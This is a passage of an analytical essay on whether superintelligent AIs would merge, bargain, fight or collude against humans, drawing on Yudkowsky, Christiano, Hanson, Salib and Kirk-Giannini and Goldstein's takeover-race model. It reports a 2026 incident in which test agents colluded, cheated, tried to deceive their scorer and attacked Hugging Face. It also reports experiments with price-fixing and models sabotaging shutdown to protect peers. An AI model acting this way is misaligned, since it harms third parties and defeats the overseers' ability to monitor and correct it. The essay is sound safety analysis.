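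Several proposals would reduce the danger. Clifton cites one by Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. If A demanded two-thirds when B thought half was fair, B would accept slightly less than three-quarters of the time. A would then expect just under 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. If A asked anyway, the deal would fail about a quarter of the time instead of every time. AIs could also commit in layers, agreeing to try a second bargaining procedure if their first demands clash, and then a third. An AI could also be given a harmless "surrogate goal", such as preventing simulations of clouds. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

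### Would superintelligences find the deal?

People who expect a deal can point out that superintelligences would know all this before they met. They would see that war is wasteful and hasty commitments are dangerous, and they could wait or make their commitments conditional. Yudkowsky's belief that many superintelligences would cooperate depends on their being good at this. If humans can already think of partial solutions, it would be strange if much more capable agents couldn't find better ones.

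Kokotajlo replies that an AI might commit while it was still young and less wise. The race rewards agents for committing before they understand the situation, so wisdom may come too late. He also answers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, arguing that an AI could bind itself to a lifelong grudge by changing its code, which hardly any human can do. But he isn't certain the problem is big, and he calls his claims "weakly held".

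Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight even though they can inspect one another and make binding agreements. Early AGIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can build a trustworthy successor. Even if they could build one, they might fall behind while doing so. And some agents may be so complex that nobody can find out how willing they are to fight without running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

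Two of these reasons apply mainly to the early years, so a deal seems much more likely between mature superintelligences with roughly stable power than between new ones whose relative strength changes every month. But the early years come first, and any deal or war then could determine which AIs are left to bargain later.

If bargaining fails, the war that follows may also leave a single power. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the winner of a war decides everything from then on, so a war between two AIs leaves one ruler. Suppose two AIs have a 60% chance of reaching a deal, half of all deals are mergers, and two-thirds of wars have a single winner. The chance of ending with one power is then 30% from merging plus about 27% from war, or about 57%. If better bargaining raised the chance of a deal to 80%, the total would fall slightly, to about 53%, because a deal is less likely than a war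 to leave a single power in this example.

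## Whether AIs would side with each other against humans

AIs that can't agree on a merger, or that expect to fight each other later, might still agree on what to do about humans. Yudkowsky makes this claim in item 34 of *AGI Ruin*. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the 20 to cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably.

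Item 35 applies this to a common safety proposal, having AIs with different goals check each other's work. If the designer wants staples and the checker wants paperclips, humans hope the checker will report any dangerous design. The designer may not know what the checker wants, but it can offer half the universe, which is a good offer to almost any AI that can use more resources.

Humans would have to offer the checker more for reporting the designer than it expects to gain by conspiring. Suppose the checker values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, and would get half of everything if the conspiracy succeeds and nothing if it fails. If humans promise it 1% of everything, it does better by staying silent whenever the conspiracy has more than a 2% chance of success. At a 50% chance, humans would have to promise more than a quarter of everything. An AI with modest wants might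 accept much less, as long as it was sure of getting it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the proposal to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who have a chest of treasure and reward any sociopath who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if humans used such AIs to help build a superintelligence that served humanity, completing it would end the AIs' hopes of getting the universe's resources for themselves. The AIs would therefore look hardest for ways to collude when the project was about to succeed.

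Another page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, relies less on code. It argues that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without granting any to humans, if humans "could not put up much of a fight". Yudkowsky and Soares do say that AIs could inspect each other's minds or build a successor they both trust, while humans couldn't tell whether a proposed successor's design was honest. But even humans who could read code perfectly would get little from the AIs if they had nothing to offer or threaten them with, and humans with enough leverage might be left alone even if they understood no code. Humans would probably have some leverage in the early years, while AIs still depended on human-run power stations and chip factories.

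### Rivals who divide the spoils

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) that to exclude us, AIs would only need to communicate better with each other than with humans. They wouldn't need to read each other's code.

Ruthenis imagines a tribe that two industrial nations have come to colonise. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the nations' envoys meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe. The nation that received the offer hints at it to win small concessions from its rival. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and eventually makes a better offer. The tribe isn't there to improve its bid, so the nations make a deal at its expense.

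The nations feel no loyalty to each other, and neither has set out to betray the tribe. But the story assumes that they can offer each other more than the tribe can offer either. If the tribe controlled the only harbour, for example, slow communication might matter less.

European powers often behaved like these two nations. They fought each other for centuries, yet divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. In 1900, eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan, sent troops to China to suppress the Boxer Rebellion. Russia and Japan were at war with each other by 1904, and Germany was at war with the other four by the end of August 1914. The eight powers' rivalry did not stop them from acting together against China, even though they never became a single power.

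A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that colonisers mostly competed with each other, and that various tribes took sides. When Ruthenis asked how often this left the tribes better off, the commenter agreed that it generally didn't, but said their fates varied widely. The Cherokee, for instance, did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the choice of allies seems to have mattered. Siam remained independent partly because it lay between British and French colonies. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to keep its central region as a buffer, although Siam was not a party to the agreement.

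The colonial record supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Rivals often make deals that harm a weaker party, but their rivalry sometimes gives that party a chance to survive. The comparison also may not apply well to AIs, because colonisers needed local guides, soldiers and labour, while mature superintelligences might need nothing from humans.

### One law for AIs and humans

Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees protected by the robots' own law, and he doesn't think this protection requires the robots to share our values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but that later societies developed trade, contracts, law and treaties for dealing with strangers. These methods only require the strangers to be similar enough to us to use them.

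AIs could agree to rob humans, but Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that this would be risky for the weaker AIs. A group that robs one set of victims may later turn on its own weaker members. If 20 AIs of unequal strength took everything humans owned, the weakest would have reason to worry that it would be next.

Hanson's other reason is that humans would be hard to remove from a society they were part of. They would hear early about any plan to remove them, and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest a different victim. Removing them would also harm everyone who traded with them or cared about them. If robots gain power gradually and obey the law at every step, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate us than for us to exterminate retirees.

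Dai answers that AIs able to merge wouldn't need law among themselves. Law might be less useful even to AIs that stayed separate. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement, says rules help humans because we have limited memories, favour our friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

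Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that AIs would respect human property to avoid setting a precedent. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, they argue, one AI could take what humans own without making other AIs fear for their own property. They add that humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't respect that of people from other cultures.

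The slippery slope therefore depends on whether there is an obvious line between humans and AIs. If all 20 AIs were far more capable than any human, they could easily agree to protect each other and nobody else. Drawing a line would be harder in a world that also contained many weak AIs, people with machine enhancements, and companies run by humans and AIs together. Any rule that excluded humans might then threaten some of the parties whose support it needed. Hanson's gradual transition could produce a world like that, but a takeoff lasting weeks probably wouldn't.

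Even then, law protects the weak only while those with most of the power support it. Someone who robs a pensioner today faces a police force much stronger than he is. If the parties holding most of the world's power decided to rob pensioners, nobody could stop them.

### What training selects and what an AI remembers

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. But his *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, objects to that essay's argument about AIs colluding. He thinks that what training selects for matters more than what AIs have an incentive to do.

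Suppose developers train chess programs against each other and keep only the winners. Two programs might each gain by agreeing to take turns losing, but a program that did this would lose half its games and the developers would discard it. If training similarly rewards an AI for finding flaws in other AIs' work, the AI may become very good at finding them, even if staying silent would better serve some hidden goal. Anyone who considered only the AIs' incentives would overlook this effect of training.

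*AGI Ruin* contains a reply, though Yudkowsky is discussing training in general. Developers have to train an AI where its failures don't kill anyone, then rely on it where a failure could, and its good behaviour may not carry over. The chess programs never face this change, because all their games are alike. An AI that understands its situation can also choose what it shows the people testing it. Christiano's objection is therefore more convincing for AIs whose work humans can still judge than for 20 superintelligences that could take over the world tomorrow.

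The engineer Eric Drexler argues that collusion also needs conditions such as memory and shared context. An AI that forgets each task when it finishes, and knows only what the task requires, can't easily keep its side of a bargain or tell whether anyone else has kept theirs. According to another comment on Ruthenis's essay, much ordinary software already works this way. An AI used like this might evaluate a treatment plan for an intensive care patient, then milliseconds later check whether a building is stable, with no memory of the patient.

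Ruthenis's essay also describes a kind of collusion that would need no messages. There is usually one best way to reason about a problem, so as superintelligences improved, their reasoning would become more alike. Each could then predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without discussing it. A third criminal, whom they barely know, gives a different story, and the police see that he is lying.

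Superintelligent AIs would not necessarily cooperate just because they reason alike. Two perfect chess players reason alike, and each still tries to beat the other. To cooperate on this basis, the AIs would also have to conclude that their choices were so closely linked that one's betrayal would mean the others were betraying too. That is more doubtful when their goals and positions differ.

A more practical problem for Drexler's approach is that memory and context make an AI more useful. Every developer would have to give up some of that usefulness by limiting them, and any that didn't might gain customers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that current models can send each other secret messages, even when trained separately. Drexler's argument works best for a world of limited AI services. It gives us a reason to avoid building 20 superintelligences with long-term goals of their own, but less reason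 to think we could control them.

### Giving AIs a reason to deal with humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing AIs' incentives. Salib explains the paper in Filan's interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner who finds that it has the wrong goals can switch it off or retrain it, and either way the AI gets almost nothing it wants. A capable AI therefore has a reason to escape, and to disable humans before they can respond. Humans have a similar reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack, though both would do better if neither did.

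A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if either side broke it, no court would survive to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. For example, humans could rent computing power to an AI in exchange for a cure for one kind of cancer. Courts would survive a breach of that contract and could enforce it. Each contract would create some new value, and the two sides could keep making new ones. They can fight an all-out war only once, so Salib argues that the gains from endless trade could outweigh what either side would gain by attacking.

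But a successful attack on humans would also have lasting benefits. Suppose an AI gains 4 a year from trading with humans but could gain 5 a year by seizing everything they own, so attacking gains it an extra 1 every year. If it values each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's, the extra gains are worth 10 in total, and it will attack unless it would lose more than 10 in the war. A more patient AI, which uses 0.99 instead of 0.9, will attack unless it would lose more than 100. So trade reliably protects humans only if the AI gains more from trading with them than it would from seizing what they own.

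Salib thinks AIs could benefit from hiring humans for longer than most people expect. In his example, Alice is the best tax lawyer in the world and bills $2,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $1,000 in billings. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $700 by hiring her. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for the same reason.

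Filan replies that the wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might cost an AI more than doing it. Salib accepts that both could happen. He also says that the proposal works only for AIs that are strong enough to be a threat but weak enough to have something to fear from war. If both sides could foresee that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they might fight immediately. He says we should be "medium worried" about that.

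The model has humans on one side and AIs on the other. With 20 AIs, an AI considering an attack would also have to consider that, once humans were gone, it would share the world with 19 AIs that had just helped to destroy a weaker party. A weak AI with legal rights might prefer a system that protected it to a share of the spoils that it couldn't defend. But if the AIs could make binding agreements, they could remove this worry before they attacked.

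Groups that cooperate less well than those around them can still do well. Cats are good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to neuter cats. Vets make it easy, and neighbours disapprove of owners who don't do it. Many cats live comfortably under this arrangement, but only humans decide its terms.

The Amish can negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue. Hospitals can trust this promise without knowing a patient's intentions, because an Amish person who starts a lawsuit can expect to be expelled from the community. Humans might similarly make promises that AIs could trust, even though nobody could inspect a human the way they would inspect a program. But the Amish don't form groups of more than a few hundred people and have almost no professional leaders, so it is hard for them to protect their way of life from changes in the society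 around them. They are thriving in North America but couldn't preserve their culture in Europe.

### If some of the AIs care about humans

Cats live well mostly because people like them, and some of the 20 superintelligences might similarly care about humans. Yudkowsky's equilibrium leaves out this possibility, which could be important. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge it in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, where they say that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us".

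If each of the 20 had the 10% chance of sharing humanity's values that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

But the chances might not be independent. If every developer used similar methods and made the same mistake, the AIs would probably turn out all friendly or all unfriendly. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one was friendly would be only 10%, the same as with a single AI. If this case and full independence are equally likely, the chance is about 49%.

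A friendly minority would have to bargain with the other AIs, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states can gain influence by joining coalitions. The table extends the earlier example of two AIs bargaining over resources, treating the majority as one party and the minority as the other. It shows the smallest share the minority would accept instead of war, and the share it would get if the two sides split the gains from peace equally.

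| Minority's chance of winning a war | Share that war destroys | Least the minority would accept | Minority's share if savings are split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.015% |

Even the smallest of these shares is many times what it would take to keep humans alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. A minority that owned 0.01% of all resources would have a share about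 220,000 times as large as that fraction.

The essay on sunlight argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, even though it would lose very little by doing so. The loss would be like $77 to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, and he won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects indifferent AIs to spare us because it would take few resources. It doesn't apply to an AI that wants humans to live, which could give up the sunlight from its own share. For humans to survive, the majority of AIs would only have to prefer letting that AI keep its share to fighting for it.

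It could be hard to build even one such AI, though. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. An AI might behave well today for many reasons, most of which wouldn't lead it to give humans a good future once it had the power to choose. For example, it might want to keep humans alive in conditions that few of them would choose.

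Timing is also a problem. The friendly AIs would have to reach an agreement before humans died in a war between the others.

Caring about humans would also make an AI easier to blackmail. If the majority knew that the minority would give up half its resources to save humanity, it could threaten humans to get that half. In the first row of the table, this would cut the minority's share from 18% to 9%. Humans could still live very well on that if the majority kept its word and didn't repeat the threat.

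## How AI agents have coordinated in tests and incidents

AI agents weaker than superintelligences have already cooperated on a large scale against their developer's wishes. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has seen superintelligences bargain with one another.

OpenAI published its own account and also let three outside investigators, from the AI testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, examine the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and recorded reasoning. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.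 They warn that these analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

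On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in a software service that other agents were using, and it asked for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to obtain the flags by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scoring program there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

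The agents had pooled their work very effectively, but they were acting on a shared mistake, and none of this helped their scores. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier.

### Who joined, and why

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The other 500 did not necessarily refuse, since most had probably stopped running or weren't using the board at the time. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 were in this group.

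Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway, one of them because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. No agent is known to have alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

An AI analyst also sorted the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one. The investigators didn't have time to check these results carefully.

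| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

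So most agents expected some benefit for their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. In one line OpenAI published, an agent considers doing research to "help peer". It notes that its own task wouldn't benefit, but the group might find a general method if someone had more time.

The essay *Help peer* takes its title from this line and argues that the line is evidence against AIs being naturally good at cooperating. The agent looked for a way that helping would serve its own task, rather than treating the other agent's task as its own, even though both were probably copies of the same model. The essay predicts that a data centre full of such agents would behave like the Greek gods, who helped each other when they felt like it or had something to gain.

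Other transcripts fit this reading less well. Some agents passed on their notes as their runs were ending, when they could expect nothing in return. One called its work for the others "altruistic" because it would stop running before the results arrived. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others while focusing on their own tasks.

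Some agents even ran experiments that could make them fail their tasks. "Recruiters" looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressed them hard. When one volunteer hesitated, a recruiter argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it. The recruiter added that the information would save hundreds of others.

The agents that volunteered for these sacrifices may have given up very little. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that giving up this chance would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3. It would volunteer even if it cared about another agent's success only a hundredth as much as its own. Agents with more to lose could be less generous. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment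 called off its own version minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

### How united the agents were

The agents divided up the work and followed leaders. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, either directly or through others. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, including a right to veto risky actions. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

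But these rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with its plan. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Trust was also a problem because anyone on the board could use any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

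The agents often followed instructions without knowing much about who had sent them. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An outsider who got onto the board could presumably have given orders too. *Help peer* warns of a similar weakness in AIs that identify with their copies, since an impostor could pose as a copy.

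The agents briefly came close to being an effective singleton in relation to Hugging Face. Early on 12 July a large fraction of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. Activity on the board fell sharply.

### Copies whose goals did not conflict

The incident shows that AI agents can organise themselves without permission and without reading each other's code. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligences with different goals.

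About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also built. Copies communicate more easily because they tend to interpret things the same way. The first request for help was so short that an outsider would have struggled to understand it, yet other agents responded quickly. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks.

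Training had also prepared the agents to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents. For some tasks it gave agents an official tool for talking to each other. It believes they generalised from this to situations where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. Improvised communication sometimes appeared during training, which then reinforced it. In one of the main model's training runs, the more serious forms of it became sharply more common.

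Christiano had suggested that training could make AIs good at exposing each other, but in this case, if OpenAI is right, training made them more likely to collude.

The agents' goals also hardly conflicted. Each agent's goal was to pass its own test, and one agent's success did not stop another from succeeding. A general way to deceive the scorer would have worked for all of them. But if two AIs were dividing the resources in space, whatever one got, the other couldn't have. Even if the 700 agents had cooperated perfectly, this would tell us little about whether they could have agreed on how to divide something they all wanted.

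Cooperation extended beyond a single model, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the board and took part in the attack. But all the agents had the same developer and were taking the same test. A better comparison would pair AIs from rival developers and give them something to compete for.

### Experiments with competing interests

Controlled experiments come closer to this, although most also use copies of one model. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of five agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the amount left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, 25 remain and grow to 50, so the same catch the next month would empty the lake.

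The agents could talk to each other after fishing, yet all but the strongest models failed to keep the fish from running out. Even the best model made them last the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. The five agents in each group were copies of one model, so shared weights weren't enough to make them cooperate when they competed for the same fish. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to agree on who should catch less.

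AI agents can find it easier to cooperate when others bear the cost. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and never suggested colluding. The agents couldn't message each other but could see each other's past prices. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. Small changes in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

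This experiment resembles the claim about twenty superintelligences more closely than the fishing game does, because the two sellers gain by treating an outsider badly. Each seller only has to realise that cutting its price could start a price war, so they don't need to like each other or sign an agreement. But the customers had no way to respond, so they couldn't offer one seller a better deal to stop cooperating with the other, as humans might try to do with AIs.

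Models from different developers can also collude. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation where competing models each operate a vending machine. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, though its instructions only told it to make as much money as possible. But it also exploited those competitors. When one asked where to buy stock, it recommended expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself. This is an anecdote from a simulation, so it is weak evidence of how often models would behave this way.

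In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models from several developers jobs that could lead to another AI being shut down. The models sometimes deliberately introduced errors or disabled the shutdown process to save the other AI, especially if it had cooperated with them before. This suggests that models may side with each other against their overseers even without a deal. But saving the other AI didn't require a model to give up any goal of its own, so we can't infer from this experiment how it would treat a rival.

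No experiment has involved superintelligent agents with conflicting long-term goals. Existing evidence makes it more plausible that such agents would cooperate against humans than that they would settle their own disputes, because the agents in these cases cooperated most readily when any harm fell on others.

### A world of near-copies

The agents in the Hugging Face attack may still be a good guide to future AIs if most of those are also copies of a few models. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for something close to this in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). He expected training an advanced AI to cost far more than running one, so whoever trained the first could run many copies, and most other organisations would find it cheaper to license that AI than to build their own. Competitors that did build their own would probably imitate a method that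 had already worked.

Hubinger concluded that AIs of the same period would probably be very similar, and might share nearly all their weights. This would make it easy for them to coordinate, and would make disasters caused by failed bargaining between AIs relatively unlikely. A world where many organisations use AI could therefore be much less divided than it looks.

Suppose ten equally powerful companies each rely on an AI to run their affairs, and six of them license the same model. If every AI serves its company, each company has 10% of the power. If the six copies secretly put each other's interests first, they form a bloc with 60%. Someone counting companies would miss this bloc, and so would a regulator that relied on competition between them.

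Whether the six copies would form a bloc depends on their goals. If the model's real goal is to fill the universe with staples, all six share it and have almost nothing to bargain over. But if each copy aims to make its own company win, or to be the one that survives, they are rivals despite having identical weights. The fishing agents were rivals in this way, since each sought a larger catch for itself. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger for AIs that share a hidden goal about the world than for AIs that faithfully pursue their owners' competing interests.

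Competing developers also weaken it. Most businesses license models, as he expected, but several companies train their own. Similar training methods might give these models similar habits without giving them the same goals. For instance, two AIs that had both learned to seek resources would be alike but would have strong reason to compete.

If Hubinger is right about the AIs' goals as well as their designs, they would be on the same side from the start and would not need to merge or conquer one another to become a single power.

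## A first arrival that attacks its rivals

If the AIs' goals conflict, one of them might become the only power by disabling the others before they could protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between the first AI's attack and the second AI's defence. The paper seems to still be a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists it without a journal.

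### When the leader wins

The model is about AIs that plan strategically and seek power. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, which ends once the AI is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. This may happen before the AI reaches strong superintelligence, the point at which Bostrom's takeoff ends. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence.

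The model has four durations:

- *Takeoff time* (T) is how long each AI's takeoff lasts.
- *Lag* (L) is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- *Attack time* (A) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (D) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the first AI can attack at time T + A. The second AI's defence is ready at time L + T + D. The first AI therefore wins if

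T + A < L + T + D.

T appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 15. If the second AI arrives 20 days after the leader, its defence is ready on day 35, five days after the attack, and the leader wins. If the lag is only 10 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and both AIs survive. With the same lag, the result is the same whether the takeoffs last a week or ten years. Because the second AI starts late, defending as fast as the leader can attack is not enough.

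This seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought the length and shape of the takeoff would affect whether one project could dominate. But takeoff time cancels only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the second AI's takeoff lasted eight days longer than the first's, those days would add to the lag. In the example with a 10-day lag, its defence would be ready three days too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that AIs designed to share human values might be slightly less capable because of their extra constraints, and this could slow them down in the same way.

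### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations in advance, but we can still put a lower limit on the chance of a single power, because either of two conditions is enough to produce one. The first is that the lag is longer than the attack time, so the leader strikes before the second AI has finished its takeoff. The second is that defence takes longer than attack, so the second AI loses even if it starts at almost the same moment.

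Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long. The table shows the probabilities this person might assign to the six possible orderings of these three durations.

| Durations, longest first | Probability | Single power? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
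| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact values |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact values |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. The true figure could be higher, because the lag and the defence together may take longer than the attack even when neither does alone. For instance, if a defence takes exactly half as long as an attack, the case in the fifth row always ends in a single power and the case in the sixth never does, which brings the total to 0.96.

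These probabilities are illustrative, and the two rows in which the lag is the longest duration contribute 0.90 of the 0.92. Someone who doubts that the lag would be much longer than an attack has little reason to accept the result.

The other method gives each duration a normal distribution (a bell curve). The sum L + D − A then also has a normal distribution, and the leader wins whenever that sum is above zero. The next table gives the draft's two examples, with standard deviations in brackets.

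| Lag | Attack | Defence | L + D − A | Chance of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | Nearly 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | About 0.003 |

Both answers are nearly certain partly because the standard deviations are small. If the lag and the attack time in the second row each had a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a single power would be about 20%.

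### Whether the leader would attack

So far, the leader attacks automatically. In a later version of the model, it attacks only if this has the higher expected utility. If p is its chance of winning, it attacks when

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(no attack).

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 0.6. The worse failure would be, the more likely victory must be for an attack to be worthwhile.

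| Value of a failed attack | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Any chance at all |
| 0.5 | More than 20% |
| 0 | More than 60% |
| −1 | More than 80% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, and peace to be worth somewhat more than a failed attack, which wastes resources and might lead the rival to retaliate or stop trading. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The second AI should nearly always defend, because a defence with even a small chance of being ready in time is better than none.

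They also suggest limiting what each AI knows about the other's capabilities, so that the leader is less sure of winning. In Fearon's theory, such secrets are a cause of war because they make it harder for the sides to find a deal. The two views are compatible, because this model assumes that the sides can't make a deal. Secrecy might therefore prevent a war between AIs that can't bargain and cause one between AIs that can.

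The second AI could also attack, but it would start late. If the leader chose to defend, the second AI would win only if the lag plus its attack time were less than the leader's defence time (L + A < D). With a 20-day lag and a 30-day attack, the leader's defence would have to take more than 50 days. Attacking would also leave the second AI exposed if the leader struck first, so it would usually do better to defend.

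This may give each AI a reason for restraint if neither knows which of them is first. Suppose again that an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 15 and the lag is 20 days. Each AI thinks it has a 50% chance of being first. It values victory at 1, peace at 0.6, and both destruction and a failed attack at 0.

An AI that attacks wins only if it is first, so attacking is worth 0.5 whether its rival attacks or only defends. Defending is worth 0.6 if the rival also only defends, but 0.3 if the rival attacks, because the defence is then ready in time only if the AI is first. The AI therefore defends if it expects its rival only to defend, and attacks if it expects an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think uncertainty about who is first generally favours defence. In this example, that uncertainty makes peace possible, but only if each AI trusts the other not to attack.

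### Ten rivals

To become the only power, the leader has to defeat every rival. If it has a 0.9 chance against each of ten rivals and these chances are independent, its chance of defeating them all is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

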